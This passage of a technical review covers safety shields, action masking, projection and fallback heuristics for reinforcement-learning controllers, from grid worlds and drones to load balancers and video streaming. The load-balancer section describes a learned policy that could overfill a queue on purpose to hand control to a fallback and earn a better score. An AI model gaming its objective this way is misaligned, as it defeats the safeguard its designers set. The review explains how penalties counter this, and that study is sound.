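A shield affects what a policy learns as well as what it does, because training behind a shield never includes the results of the policy's unsafe choices. In games and small simulators, shielded programs usually learn faster than unshielded ones, but some learn more slowly or settle on a worse policy. The result depends largely on how the learning program treats the actions the shield replaced.

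### Credit for an action that never happened

Take the five-job queue with three jobs waiting and the server at speed 1. The policy proposes slowing down to speed 0, and a post-shield keeps the server at speed 1. Suppose the reward is −1 per unit of speed, to represent the cost of energy. The program receives a reward of −1 and has to decide whether to credit it to the action it proposed or to the one the server took. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four methods:

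| Method | What the program records |
|---|---|
| Naive | Slowing down earned −1 |
| Safe action | Staying at speed 1 earned −1 |
| Penalty | Slowing down earned −6 (the reward of −1 and a penalty of 5) |
| Both | Staying at speed 1 earned −1, and slowing down earned −6 |

The naive record correctly describes the server and shield together, since proposing to slow down here does result in speed 1, but it misdescribes the server alone. While the shield is on, the policy loses nothing by making this proposal. However, a neural network generalises between similar states, so one trained on the naive record may estimate that slowing down also saves no energy with two jobs waiting, when it is allowed and does save energy. If the shield picks its replacements at random, the records are also noisy, because the same proposal sometimes leads to speed 1 and sometimes to speed 2.

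*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends crediting the action that the shield chose. This suits Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. It works less well for proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly. PPO is on-policy, meaning it assumes the current policy produced the training data. That assumption fails if, for example, the policy would stay at speed 1 in 5 percent of cases and the shield raises that to 90 percent.

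Penalizing the program for proposing an action the shield blocks teaches it to avoid that action without letting the accident happen. In theory, the penalty doesn't change which policy is best under the shield, because a policy that proposes only permitted actions never incurs it. But it can change what the program learns in a limited time. A program that explores at random often triggers the shield near the edge of the safe set, so it may learn to stay away from the edge even when the best route runs along it.

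Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the problem by having the policy rank several actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action and chooses another only if every ranked action is unsafe. The replacement therefore usually comes from the policy's own ranking, and the program can update its estimates for several actions in one step.

### Masking in PPO and Q-learning

When a pre-shield masks unsafe actions from a fixed set, the action the policy chooses is always the one executed, so it is clear which action to credit. The learning algorithm must still account for the mask.

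In PPO, the mask sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If the policy network gives slowing down a probability of 50 percent, keeping the same speed 30 percent and speeding up 20 percent, blocking the first raises the other two to 60 and 40 percent.

Q-learning needs a change in its update rule. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. Krasowski and colleagues restrict the maximum to permitted actions. Suppose the estimates in the next state are −2 for a blocked action and −6 and −7 for the two permitted ones. With r = −1 and γ = 0.9, the correct target is −1 + 0.9 × (−6) = −6.4. Without the restriction, the update would use the blocked action's estimate and the target would be −2.8. The error would spread to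 earlier states, and experience would not correct it because the program can never try the blocked action.

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose a mask that scales the policy's whole action range down to the safe range. If a car's wheels can turn 45 degrees either way but only turns of up to 22 degrees are safe, a request for 30 degrees becomes 14.7, and a request for 10 becomes 4.9. Both ranges must have the same centre. If an action has several components, the safe set must also be a box, with a separate range for each component, so the designer often has to exclude some safe actions.

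### Why projection can leave the policy with nothing to learn from

Programs that choose continuous actions often train two networks, a critic that estimates how good each action is and a policy that chooses the actions. Training shifts the policy's actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Suppose the largest safe steering angle is 22 degrees and the best angle is 15. With projection, outputs of 25, 30 and 40 degrees all turn the wheels by 22 degrees and earn the same reward. The critic correctly learns that these outputs are equally good, so its estimate is flat in that range, and a policy that outputs 30 degrees gets no signal to reduce the angle.

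Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and illustrate it with a simulated four-rotor drone. After 50 updates, the policy was still proposing unsafe actions, and projecting them onto the safe set did not give the best safe action. An inaccurate critic may do better than a perfect one here because its estimate isn't completely flat.

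Some designers build the projection into the policy, so that the training algorithm can calculate how the executed action responds to a change in the proposed one. This doesn't remove the aliasing, since requests for 30 degrees and 29 degrees both still become 22, and the calculated response is zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable value is the same whether or not the projection is part of the policy. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, the updates are also identical. For deterministic policies the updates differ, and in the experiments aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy.

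When the projection is outside the policy, the usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as w · ‖u − u_safe‖², where u is the proposed action, u_safe is its projection and w sets the strength. With w = 0.1, requests for 25, 30 and 40 degrees receive penalties of 0.9, 6.4 and 32.4, so the critic's estimate now slopes back towards the safe range. A constant penalty treats these requests equally and so provides no slope between them. Markgraf and colleagues report that proportional penalties often worked better than constant ones in earlier studies, including one on real quadrotors. They also propose a similar remedy for projections inside the policy. With suitable remedies, placing the projection inside the policy matched or outperformed placing it outside in a range of tasks.

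### What a shield costs in the long run

A learning algorithm can still converge with a shield in place. The shield acts as part of the algorithm's environment, which determines how likely each outcome of a proposed action is. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield and the original MDP together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one.

Their argument has two conditions. The rule for choosing replacements must stay fixed, because the probabilities in an MDP can't change over time. If a shield updates itself every 1,000 episodes, the guarantee doesn't apply while the shield is still changing. The program must also have access to the shield's memory. In the water tank, a newly opened valve must stay open for a while. If the program observed only the water level, closing the valve would sometimes work and sometimes not, for no visible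 reason.

Convergence is of little use if the shield has excluded the good policies. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a fully permissive shield, which they call a "perfect" filter, excludes no safe policies. A policy trained and later run with the same perfect filter approaches the total reward of the best policy that never fails.

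Whatever the policy proposes, the policy and filter together behave as a safe policy, so they can't earn more reward than the best safe policy. The filter doesn't change any action the best safe policy proposes, so the program can still find that policy, and it earns as much as before.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards, unchanging dynamics and a start inside the safe set, but its most demanding assumption is the perfect filter. The coarse shield for the queue, which merges similar queue lengths, fails this assumption because it forbids the server to go idle with two jobs waiting. If idling saves energy, this shield lowers performance however long the agent trains. The theorem also requires failure to have zero probability. It doesn't extend to shields that accept some risk, because no such shield can allow every acceptable policy while blocking all the others, as the two-branch example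 shows. Since the comparison is with the best safe policy, a dangerous policy may still earn more reward.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots. In one, a small car drives to a goal among four pillars. In the other, it follows a circle as fast as it can inside a square wall. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre before each action and allowed no violations. Another needed less computation because it relied on a neural network's estimate of safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

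On the goal task, filtered and unfiltered training with the same algorithm converged to similar rewards. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to much faster learning and a higher final reward. The theorem doesn't predict learning speed, and it can't explain the higher reward, because an unfiltered program could in principle find the same policy. The filter must have made learning easier. Oh and colleagues suggest that the circle task rewards speed, which drives an unfiltered car into the wall, whereas the shortest path to the goal often avoids the obstacles anyway. If so, a filter saves the most experience on tasks where pursuing reward also leads toward danger.

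### Grid worlds, drones and Pac-Man

The 2018 experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues already showed most of what later studies found. In one of them, Pac-Man earned a reward only after visiting every cell of a 5-by-18 maze without meeting the ghost. With a shield, the program cleared the maze from the first episode onward. Without one, an untrained program dies long before it reaches the reward, so it has nothing to learn from. The shield keeps it alive long enough to reach the reward by chance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that shields save the most samples when rewards are rare.

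In the water tank experiment, both tested algorithms reached the best policy with or without a shield, but took far fewer episodes with one. With a shield, a simulated car with eight distance sensors learned more quickly to drive around a block and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

The results were less favourable in a grid of 15 by 9 cells, where a robot had to visit several regions in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Alshiekh and colleagues had the robot rank either one or three actions, with and without penalties. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty found the best path. The other shielded versions were safe but settled on worse paths. When the robot proposes only one action, the shield has to pick any replacement itself and may send the robot somewhere unhelpful. The penalties probably made the robot keep too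 far from the obstacle, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites work from 2021 that brought shields with a limited look-ahead to Atari games, and adds two demonstrations with a delivery drone in a grid world. Both used pre-shields and a version of PPO that accepts masks. In the first, a second drone might try to cause a collision, and the shield was built on the assumption that it always would. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded program eventually learned to avoid the other drone and earned a reward similar to the shielded program's, but the shielded program had no collisions and needed only a fraction of the training time.

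The second demonstration replaced the hostile drone with wind, which had a 5 percent chance of pushing the program's drone off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The unshielded program learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the program still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. It learned faster and collected more reward than the unshielded program, because collisions reduced the reward. With a threshold of 0, it had to fly around a building, and the longer route lowered its final reward.

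Pranger and Könighofer built their 2026 toolkit on MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, and tested it on two tasks with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10 percent chance of slipping in the direction of the tile's slope. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

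In the second task, another agent patrolled the grid and could catch the learner. The shield allowed only actions that carried no risk of capture, however the patrol moved. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably. The unshielded one never learned to avoid capture, even though the patrol followed a fixed route. The unshielded drone did better than this, so a shield's advantage depends a good deal on how hard it is to learn to avoid the hazard without one.

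The toolkit's models match its grid worlds by construction, so a test without captures or collisions confirms that the software works but can't show whether a shield would still work if its model were wrong. The comparison of learning speed is also somewhat uneven, because the shielded program starts with information about the hazard that the unshielded one has to learn, and a count of training episodes leaves out the work of building the model. The grid is also small enough for a planner to compute the best policy without any learning. The reduction in training becomes useful only in systems where the safety-relevant part is small enough to model and the rest is not, and these experiments don't include such a system.

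### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three kinds of correction on the same two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane while random disturbances pushed it. They trained five common algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-learning, with ten random seeds each. All three corrections used the same safe set, and none allowed a violation. The unshielded programs still produced violations after their rewards levelled off.

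On the quadrotor, the harder task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the best average reward under naive credit, and the shield intervened less often than with projection. This is surprising, because projection changes each action as little as possible. One reason may be that projection always moves the action to the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that the next step then often has few safe choices, and that a series of unsafe proposals can soon leave almost none. Random replacement makes the program try the interior of the safe set as well. Small rounding errors also made some projections impossible to compute, so the program needed a backup.

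The method of assigning credit mattered about as much as the method of correcting actions. A penalty worked best with both replacement and projection, and gave higher rewards than the average for unshielded training. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially in PPO. A random replacement can be very different from anything the policy would have done, so it violates the on-policy assumption more than a small correction does.

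Penalties suit both tasks because the goal is to stay near a balance point well inside the safe set, so moving away from the set's edge improves both safety and reward. In the queue, by contrast, the best policy is at the edge, because a server that saves energy runs as slowly as the shield allows. The robot's task in the 15-by-9 grid may have been similar. Krasowski and colleagues warn that penalties may need careful tuning on other tasks, or fail altogether.

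The earlier studies in the review don't produce a consistent ranking either. In an energy management study, a fixed fallback did better than random replacement. In one driving study, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection, but another found masking less successful, possibly because its mask offered only three actions. Of the 47 studies of provably safe learning in the review, only a few used physical machines, and only two dealt with computing networks.

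### When a shield makes learning worse

A program can learn from unsafe mistakes, such as falling off a cliff, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this experience can help it generalise. A strict shield removes that experience, along with experience of any safe actions it blocks unnecessarily.

*Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023) describes a four-legged robot trained to lead a person around obstacles. Its shield suppressed risky actions by an adjustable factor. Training with the factor at zero, the strictest setting, diverged in every configuration, probably because the robot explored too little. In simulations with noisy sensors, a setting of about 0.5 worked better. The shield did help in real buildings, where the robot found its way around curtains and large boxes it had not met in training, while a policy without the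 shield failed.

If a shield is added only after training, it may block actions that the finished policy depends on. For example, if a policy has learned to let the queue fill up and then clear it in a single burst, a shield that forces the server to speed up early disrupts that plan. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), which deals with systems that combine continuous motion and discrete switches, compares training with a shield to adding one afterwards, over ten repetitions of training. Programs that trained with the shield learned a nearly optimal strategy within its limits. A shield added afterwards could contradict the learned strategy, and its interventions could then lead to a higher running cost. An unshielded program with a low penalty for violations had the lowest running cost, but it was unsafe. Raising the penalty made it safer but did not guarantee safety.

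*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects another weakness of late shields with the principle of minimum interference. Most post-shields wait until the last moment to intervene, and the safe action they then force on the policy may be far from the best. A driver who learns of a closed road only at the barrier has to turn around, while one who learns of it earlier can choose another route. Intervening as late as possible therefore gives the policy the most freedom at each step, but not necessarily the best result overall.

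### Taking the shield away

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a shield may be discarded once the program has learned an optimal policy. This is reasonable if the policy itself has learned to avoid danger, but the usual training methods don't ensure that.

With naive credit, the policy in the queue example learns that slowing down with three jobs waiting is just as good as staying at speed 1, because the shield replaces the first action with the second. If the policy settles on slowing down, nothing goes wrong while the shield is in place, but the queue can overflow once the shield is removed.

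Masking leaves a different gap, because the rescaled probabilities don't depend on the blocked action, so training in that state gives no signal to raise or lower its original probability. In the PPO example, the network gave slowing down a probability of 50 percent before the mask blocked it. Even if the program learns to choose well between the other two actions, that probability may still be 50 percent when the mask is removed.

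Penalties reduce dependence on the shield because they train the program to propose fewer unsafe actions. In the quadrotor tests of Krasowski and colleagues, programs trained with a penalty needed the fewest interventions. But removing the shield can still be unsafe even when interventions are rare. A controller that makes ten decisions per second and needs correcting once in 10,000 would, without its shield, take an unsafe action about every 17 minutes. The program also learns only about states it has visited, and a shield keeps it away from the most dangerous ones. If a fault or an unusual disturbance later puts the system in such a state, the program will not have learned how to recover.

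## Simulated servers and video streams: falling back on a simple rule

When a learned policy controls a computer system, the usual harm is a missed service level objective (SLO), a target such as a maximum response time. One slow web page does little damage, but a backlog is more serious. While requests arrive faster than the servers finish them, each new request waits longer than the last, and the queue may never clear.

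*Park* (Mao, Negi and colleagues, 2019) turned twelve problems from computer systems, including load balancing and video streaming, into standard tasks for reinforcement learning. The paper describes several ways in which these tasks differ from games and robotics. Much of the reward depends on work that arrives from outside. If a burst of large jobs follows a good decision, the reward is still low, so the program has trouble learning whether the decision or the burst was responsible. Production systems also run indefinitely, so there is no final score. And a policy can fit its training workload too closely. One load balancer learned to keep a server free for small jobs, which wasted capacity when the job sizes changed.

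Training on the live system avoids this mismatch, but real users suffer from the program's exploratory mistakes. It can also be very slow, because a video player gives feedback only every few seconds. The team estimates that training that is practical in simulation would take a single program more than ten years on the live system.

A worst-case shield needs a limit on how many requests can arrive, and few operators can state one. But for many computing tasks, engineers already know a heuristic, a simple rule that is rarely the best but works tolerably in most conditions. Most of the designs below therefore resemble Simplex and use the heuristic as the fallback policy.

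### Training wheels on a load balancer

In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to a simulated load balancer that learns while it runs. They compared the safeguard to training wheels, which limit how far a bicycle can lean while a child learns to balance.

The load balancer sends each request to one of several servers that hold copies of the same data. If no answer comes within a timeout, it can send a duplicate to another server and use whichever answer arrives first, a technique called hedging. Hedging helps when one server is unusually slow, but every duplicate adds work, so a short timeout that speeds up responses in light traffic can overload the servers in heavy traffic.

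For each request, the policy observes the length of every queue and which servers already have a copy. It then chooses a server and one of seven timeouts. Its penalty is the number of unfinished requests multiplied by the time that passes, so 40 requests waiting for a tenth of a second add 4 request-seconds. The penalties over a run add up to the total response time.

The training wheels have three parts:

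- **A safety condition.** Ideally, the monitor would check that requests arrive more slowly than the servers can finish them. It can't measure this directly, so it checks that the longest queue has fewer than 100 requests.
- **A fallback policy.** When the condition fails, each request goes to the server with the shortest queue, and hedging stops. The fallback keeps control until every queue is empty.
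- **A penalty.** The program pays an extra cost for as long as the fallback is active.

The penalty is necessary because the fallback is better than an untrained policy. Suppose a policy that chooses at random leaves 60 requests unfinished on average, and the fallback leaves 20. Without a penalty, the program can leave fewer requests unfinished by overfilling one queue as fast as possible, since this hands control to the fallback. Mao and colleagues warn that learning can then get stuck on a policy that has learned only how to trigger the fallback.

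With the penalty, the program minimises

Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) · Mᵢ + β · Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) · Fᵢ,

where tᵢ is the time of step i, Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, and Fᵢ is 1 while the fallback is active and 0 otherwise. In the experiments β was 500, so a second under the fallback cost as much as 500 additional requests waiting for that second. In the example, the fallback's cost rises from 20 to 520 per second, and triggering it no longer pays.

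The program must also start exploring again when the workload changes. A run of safety violations after a long quiet period suggests such a change, so the program makes its choices more random, then slowly reduces the randomness. Mao and colleagues set these rules by hand and doubt that the same settings would work elsewhere.

### What the theorem covers

A safeguard that discourages certain states could also keep the program from finding the best policy. Mao and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the best policy never enters a bad state, here one with at least 100 requests in some queue. Such a policy is also the best one for a modified MDP in which a system that enters a bad state never leaves the bad states and receives a reward of minus infinity.

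The proof works backwards from B, much like the algorithm for worst-case shields, to find the "doomed" states, where every action has some chance of leading towards B. In the modified MDP, all of these states have a value of minus infinity. The best original policy never visits them, so its reward is unchanged. Any other action that avoids them was already no better, and any action that risks entering one is now infinitely worse.

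The load balancer in the experiment doesn't strictly meet the condition. Requests arrive at random times, and the standard model of such arrivals sets no limit on how many can come in a short period. If 1,000 requests arrive before any of the ten servers finishes one, some queue must reach 100, whatever the policy does. The chance of this is extremely small but not zero, so every policy can enter B and every state is doomed. The training setup also uses a finite penalty and a fallback that eventually returns control, unlike the modified MDP.

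The theorem is still useful for choosing the threshold, which should be high enough that a good policy almost never reaches it. If the best policy sometimes lets a queue grow past 100, the penalty will make the program learn a worse one.

### Three sudden changes

In the experiment, ten simulated servers of different speeds handled requests whose sizes varied widely. Without warning, Mao and colleagues increased the share of small requests, then doubled the arrival rate, and finally shuffled the servers' speeds.

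After each change, the learned policy soon pushed a queue above 100 requests and triggered the fallback. The queues drained, and the program gradually found a policy for the new conditions by exploring. The longest queue always stayed below 300. Response times stayed under the 100-millisecond target, although an appendix contains the weaker claim that the system "rarely exceeds" the target early in training. A program without the fallback failed within the first 1 percent of the run. It sent too many duplicates and chose servers badly, and its queues grew without limit.

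On two of the workloads, the learned policy reduced average and 90th-percentile response times by 9.8 and 11.5 percent compared with the best fixed heuristic. The fallback alone did poorly on the slowest requests because it never hedges.

The queues' growth past 100 shows that the threshold triggers the simple rule but does not cap queue length. The researchers observed this overshoot in one simulated system rather than calculating it, and a larger burst could cause a larger overshoot. An operator who must keep every queue below 100 would have to set the threshold much lower.

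### How different is this from a shield?

Mao and colleagues contrast their method with the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, which they say apply only to simple problems with a finite table of states. They also say that a shield only protects, because it restricts actions without changing the learning objective, whereas the penalty in their own method trains the policy to avoid needing help.

The contrast was overstated even in 2019, since safety layers and barrier functions already handled continuous states, and Alshiekh and colleagues had tested penalties for blocked actions. A more important difference is that a worst-case shield uses a model to block an action before it can lead to a violation, while training wheels need no model but act only after the system has crossed the threshold. They therefore can't guarantee that the system will stay within the threshold, only that it will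 recover.

Joining the shortest queue drains the backlog only if the servers together can process requests faster than they arrive. In a real overload, the queues grow under any policy. The fallback then stays in control indefinitely, and the program learns little because its training method has to discard data from steps the fallback controlled. This load balancer cannot turn requests away or add servers, either of which would help.

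Mao and colleagues suggest the method suits systems that behave like queues, where the effects of a bad decision fade with time. They give self-driving cars as a counterexample, because a car has no fallback that is guaranteed to be safe.

### Watching the policy's uncertainty

A threshold on the system's state can catch a growing queue, but some tasks have no equally clear sign of danger. A video player downloads a video in chunks of about four seconds and chooses a quality level, or bitrate, for each. The video may stall if the bitrate is too high, and the picture is needlessly poor if it is too low. A monitor that waits for the playback buffer to run empty detects a stall only after it has begun, and it misses needlessly low bitrates entirely.

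Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead have the monitor check whether the policy is in conditions it can handle. They studied Pensieve, a neural network that chooses bitrates. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that chooses the bitrate from how much video the player has already downloaded. They tested three signals of uncertainty:

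- **Novelty of the inputs.** A program learns the range of network speeds in the training data, using the average and variability of recent measurements. It then labels each new sequence as familiar or unfamiliar. If three in a row are unfamiliar, the fallback takes over.
- **Disagreement between policies.** Five networks train on the same data from different random starting points. The monitor measures how far their action probabilities are from the average, after discarding the two most extreme networks.
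- **Disagreement between value estimates.** Five networks estimate the future reward of the same policy, and the monitor compares their estimates in a similar way.

Rotman and colleagues quantify disagreement between policies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose three policies choose the higher of two bitrates with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, and the policies' divergences from it are 0.37, 0 and 0.37, which total 0.74. If all three policies agree, the total is zero.

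For both kinds of disagreement, the fallback takes over when the variance of this total over the last five steps stays above a threshold for a set number of steps. This filters out isolated spikes, but a constant disagreement of 0.74 has zero variance and so never triggers the switch.

The researchers used recordings from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four kinds of artificial network. They set the thresholds so that all three monitors performed equally well on familiar networks, which made the comparison on unfamiliar ones fair. The score rewarded high bitrates and subtracted points for stalls and changes in quality.

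When tested on the same network it was trained on, Pensieve always beat Buffer-Based. The monitored versions performed between the two, because the monitors sometimes switched to the fallback unnecessarily. Pensieve was also trained on one of the six networks and tested on another, in all 30 combinations. In these tests, it usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random.

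All three monitors improved Pensieve's average, median and worst scores on unfamiliar networks. Novelty detection had the highest average and the highest minimum score, while disagreement between value estimates had the highest single score. Disagreement between policies did much worse, and its average score was still below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that neural networks trained from different starting points learn different but equally good policies, which disagree even on familiar networks. Avoiding constant false alarms on familiar networks required a threshold so high that the monitor missed real danger on unfamiliar ones.

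Novelty detection was also the fastest to train, taking less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight for each policy. However, it doesn't measure whether an unfamiliar network is a problem for the policy. Value estimates might, in principle, let the policy continue where it still works, which may explain their higher best score.

### Workloads that keep changing

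A fallback limits the damage when the workload changes, but the program still has to learn the new conditions without forgetting the old ones. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues studied this with ten simulated servers and request records from a commercial web service in *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (2022). Each request went to the shortest queue, and the policy chose only the hedging timeout, once every half second. Its goal was to reduce tail latency, here the response time that 95 percent of requests stay under.

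A policy trained beforehand on a different workload had tail latency 188 percent higher on one workload and 38 percent higher on another than a policy trained for each. Training on the running system without a safeguard could be even worse, with latencies as much as ten times the worst level reached with a safeguard and some runs that never recovered.

The failed runs got stuck once the queues were so long that every request took more than 300 milliseconds, the longest available timeout. All six timeouts then produced a duplicate of every request, and only the seventh option, no hedging, could drain the queues. A program exploring at random picks that option about one time in seven. Meanwhile the queues keep growing and the program keeps reaching new states, so it can't stay in any one situation long enough to learn to stop hedging.

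The safeguard disables hedging when any queue exceeds 50 requests and returns control to the agent when every queue has fallen to about three. The wide gap between these thresholds keeps the safeguard from rapidly switching on and off.

The program trains a separate policy for each workload so that learning one doesn't overwrite another. A detector recognises the current workload from the arrival rate and job sizes, and selects the matching policy. It sometimes selects the wrong one, but a 10 percent error rate did not degrade performance. Policies that also observed the workload measurements learned to handle data from other workloads. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), a longer paper by the same team, tested this design on a slowly changing workload. The design reduced tail latency by 22 percent on average compared with a single policy that kept learning.

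A general-purpose detector, which checks whether a learned model has stopped predicting the system well, did much worse. With its default settings, it kept detecting new workloads because real traffic is so irregular, and it created hundreds of models. Even after tuning, it didn't beat the single policy on the slowly changing workload. The detector that worked relied on an engineer's knowledge of which two measurements matter.

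For video streaming, Hamadanian and colleagues use a safeguard that gradually hands control to the learned policy. At first, the policy chooses bitrates only when the amount of video in the player's buffer is above a high threshold, and a buffer-based rule chooses them otherwise. The threshold falls to zero during training. This safeguard protects viewers, but it also keeps the policy from learning what to do when the buffer is nearly empty.

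Their solution is to give the policy a false buffer reading. If the buffer holds 20 seconds of video, the program may report only 4 and then update that number as though it were real. The policy learns how to handle a nearly empty buffer while the viewer still has 16 seconds to spare. This works because the buffer level is simple to calculate. Each download drains as many seconds of video as it takes to finish, then adds one chunk. In the tests, an unprotected program at first caused stalls as long as the video itself. The protected one avoided this and performed just as well by the end. The same method would be hard to use on a system whose dangerous states are harder to calculate.

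### Finding the failures in advance

The monitors of Rotman and colleagues react to anything unfamiliar. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) instead search for a policy's specific weaknesses before deployment and write a rule for each. Their system, ReGuard, measures regret, which is how much less reward the learned policy earns than the best available heuristic under the same conditions. Regret is small during a network outage because every method fails, so a large regret means the policy failed where a simple rule would have succeeded.

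A second learning program searches for the conditions with the highest regret. It found losses of 43 to 64 percent in Pensieve, Sage (which controls how fast a computer sends data), and the load balancer from the *Park* collection. When a few large jobs came before a stream of small ones, the load balancer sent 97.3 percent of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. A heuristic that chooses the server expected to finish the job first sent 81.1 percent of the small jobs to idle fast servers.

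ReGuard compares the two sets of decisions and turns the differences into rules. One rule detects danger if the new job is small, a certain slow server has a backlog, a certain fast server would still be lightly loaded after taking the job, and the load is uneven. Further rules then restrict the policy to suitable servers. If no rule applies, the policy's decision stands.

The first set of rules closed 79 to 85 percent of the performance gap in the difficult conditions. They also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, where retraining the policies often made them worse. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected policies. In each round, ReGuard learned a new set of rules from scratch, using all the failures found so far. After three rounds, the average gap the search could find had shrunk by 74 to 94 percent.

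The method's mathematical guarantee covers only the search for failures. It establishes that the policy's worst loss is at least as large as the one found, and bounds how much larger the true maximum could be in terms of two errors that are hard to measure. It doesn't establish that a protected policy is safe, and the rules don't address failures that the search missed or that every heuristic shares.

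### Checking a download before it starts

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSABR*, return to checking individual actions, as a post-shield does. They study high-resolution video over Starlink, where the connection speed can drop suddenly when a terminal switches satellites. Their monitor predicts a cautious lower estimate of the connection speed and permits a bitrate only if

chunk size / predicted speed ≤ buffer − safety margin.

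Suppose the player has 7 seconds of video in its buffer, the margin is 2 seconds, and the predicted speed is 40 megabits per second. The download may then take at most 5 seconds. A 4-second chunk at 60 megabits per second contains 240 megabits and would take 6 seconds to download, so the monitor rejects it. At 30 megabits per second the chunk would take 3 seconds, and the monitor selects that bitrate instead. If no bitrate passes the test, the monitor uses the lowest.

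If the real speed is 20 megabits per second, the download takes 6 seconds and uses part of the margin, but the video doesn't stall. At 15 megabits per second, the download takes 8 seconds and the video stalls for one second. Xie and colleagues count both cases as violations, so the count measures how often the forecast was too optimistic, including when the margin prevented a stall.

In tests on recorded Starlink connections, the share of sessions with more than ten seconds of stalling fell from 22.8 to 7.2 percent, while the overall quality score fell by 1.8 percent. The monitor accounts for only part of the improvement, because the researchers also trained the policy to avoid long stalls. Together, the monitor and the training reduced the risk of long stalls but did not eliminate it.

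### False alarms, missed dangers and delay

None of these studies compares all the triggers on the same system, but their designs imply different kinds of error:

| Trigger | Typical false alarm | Danger it can miss | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long queue | A burst that would have cleared anyway | Bad choices that leave queues short | After a backlog has formed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A new network the policy handles well | A bad choice on a familiar network | After several unusual readings |
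| Disagreeing value estimates | Different estimates for a good policy | Estimates that agree but are wrong | After several unusual readings |
| Rules from past failures | A harmless state that resembles a failure | A failure the search didn't find | At the current decision |
| Speed forecast | A forecast that is too low | A forecast that is too high | Before the download |

Waiting for several warnings in a row reduces false alarms but adds delay. If 5 percent of normal readings looked unfamiliar, independently of one another, three in a row would begin about once in 8,000 readings, or about once in nine hours of video with four-second chunks. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent, because consecutive readings share most of their data and tend to be wrong together. The delay is at least three chunks, which may be long enough for a stall to begin.

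Making a monitor more sensitive can leave the learned policy in control much less often. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tests an uncertainty monitor on a simulated local power grid, with a conventional optimisation program as the fallback. At a setting meant to miss 10 percent of critical states, the fallback removed 94.0 percent of the excess cost from constraint violations in those states. But it ran in 75.8 percent of the test episodes, and the learned policy may not be worth keeping if it controls only the remaining quarter.

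The trade-off is usually less extreme when the monitor corrects single actions. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) compares two monitors for video over Starlink, one with a fixed rule and one that becomes stricter in risky conditions. For the learned policy SABR, the second monitor reduced the share of sessions with severe stalls from 12.33 to 11.01 percent. It also changed more of the policy's choices, 12.48 percent instead of 11.26, and lowered the quality score by about 1 percent. For Pensieve, monitoring improved both quality and safety, because the avoided stalls mattered more than the lower bitrates.

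Computing time is rarely a problem in these systems. The uncertainty monitors of Rotman and colleagues took 0.5 to 4 milliseconds per decision, and the decisions are seconds apart. ReGuard's rules added less than a millisecond to each of Sage's decisions, which come every 10 milliseconds.

The delay before a trigger detects danger matters more, and how much it matters depends on whether the harm is reversible. A load balancer can wait until a queue reaches 100 requests if the servers have enough spare capacity to clear it. A video player that waits for its buffer to run empty has already interrupted the viewer, so its trigger must act before the download begins.

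## Packet queues and congestion control: certifying each action or the policy itself

A network switch may have to divide its link among a hundred queues every millisecond using out-of-date measurements, whereas a video player makes a decision every few seconds and knows exactly how full its buffer is. By the time a backlog trigger like the load balancer's reacts, the switch's queues may have overflowed. Researchers have tried two ways to get a stronger guarantee: using a post-shield to check every action before the switch carries it out, and verifying the neural network, or training it to meet a specification, before deployment.

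### Two conditions on every tick

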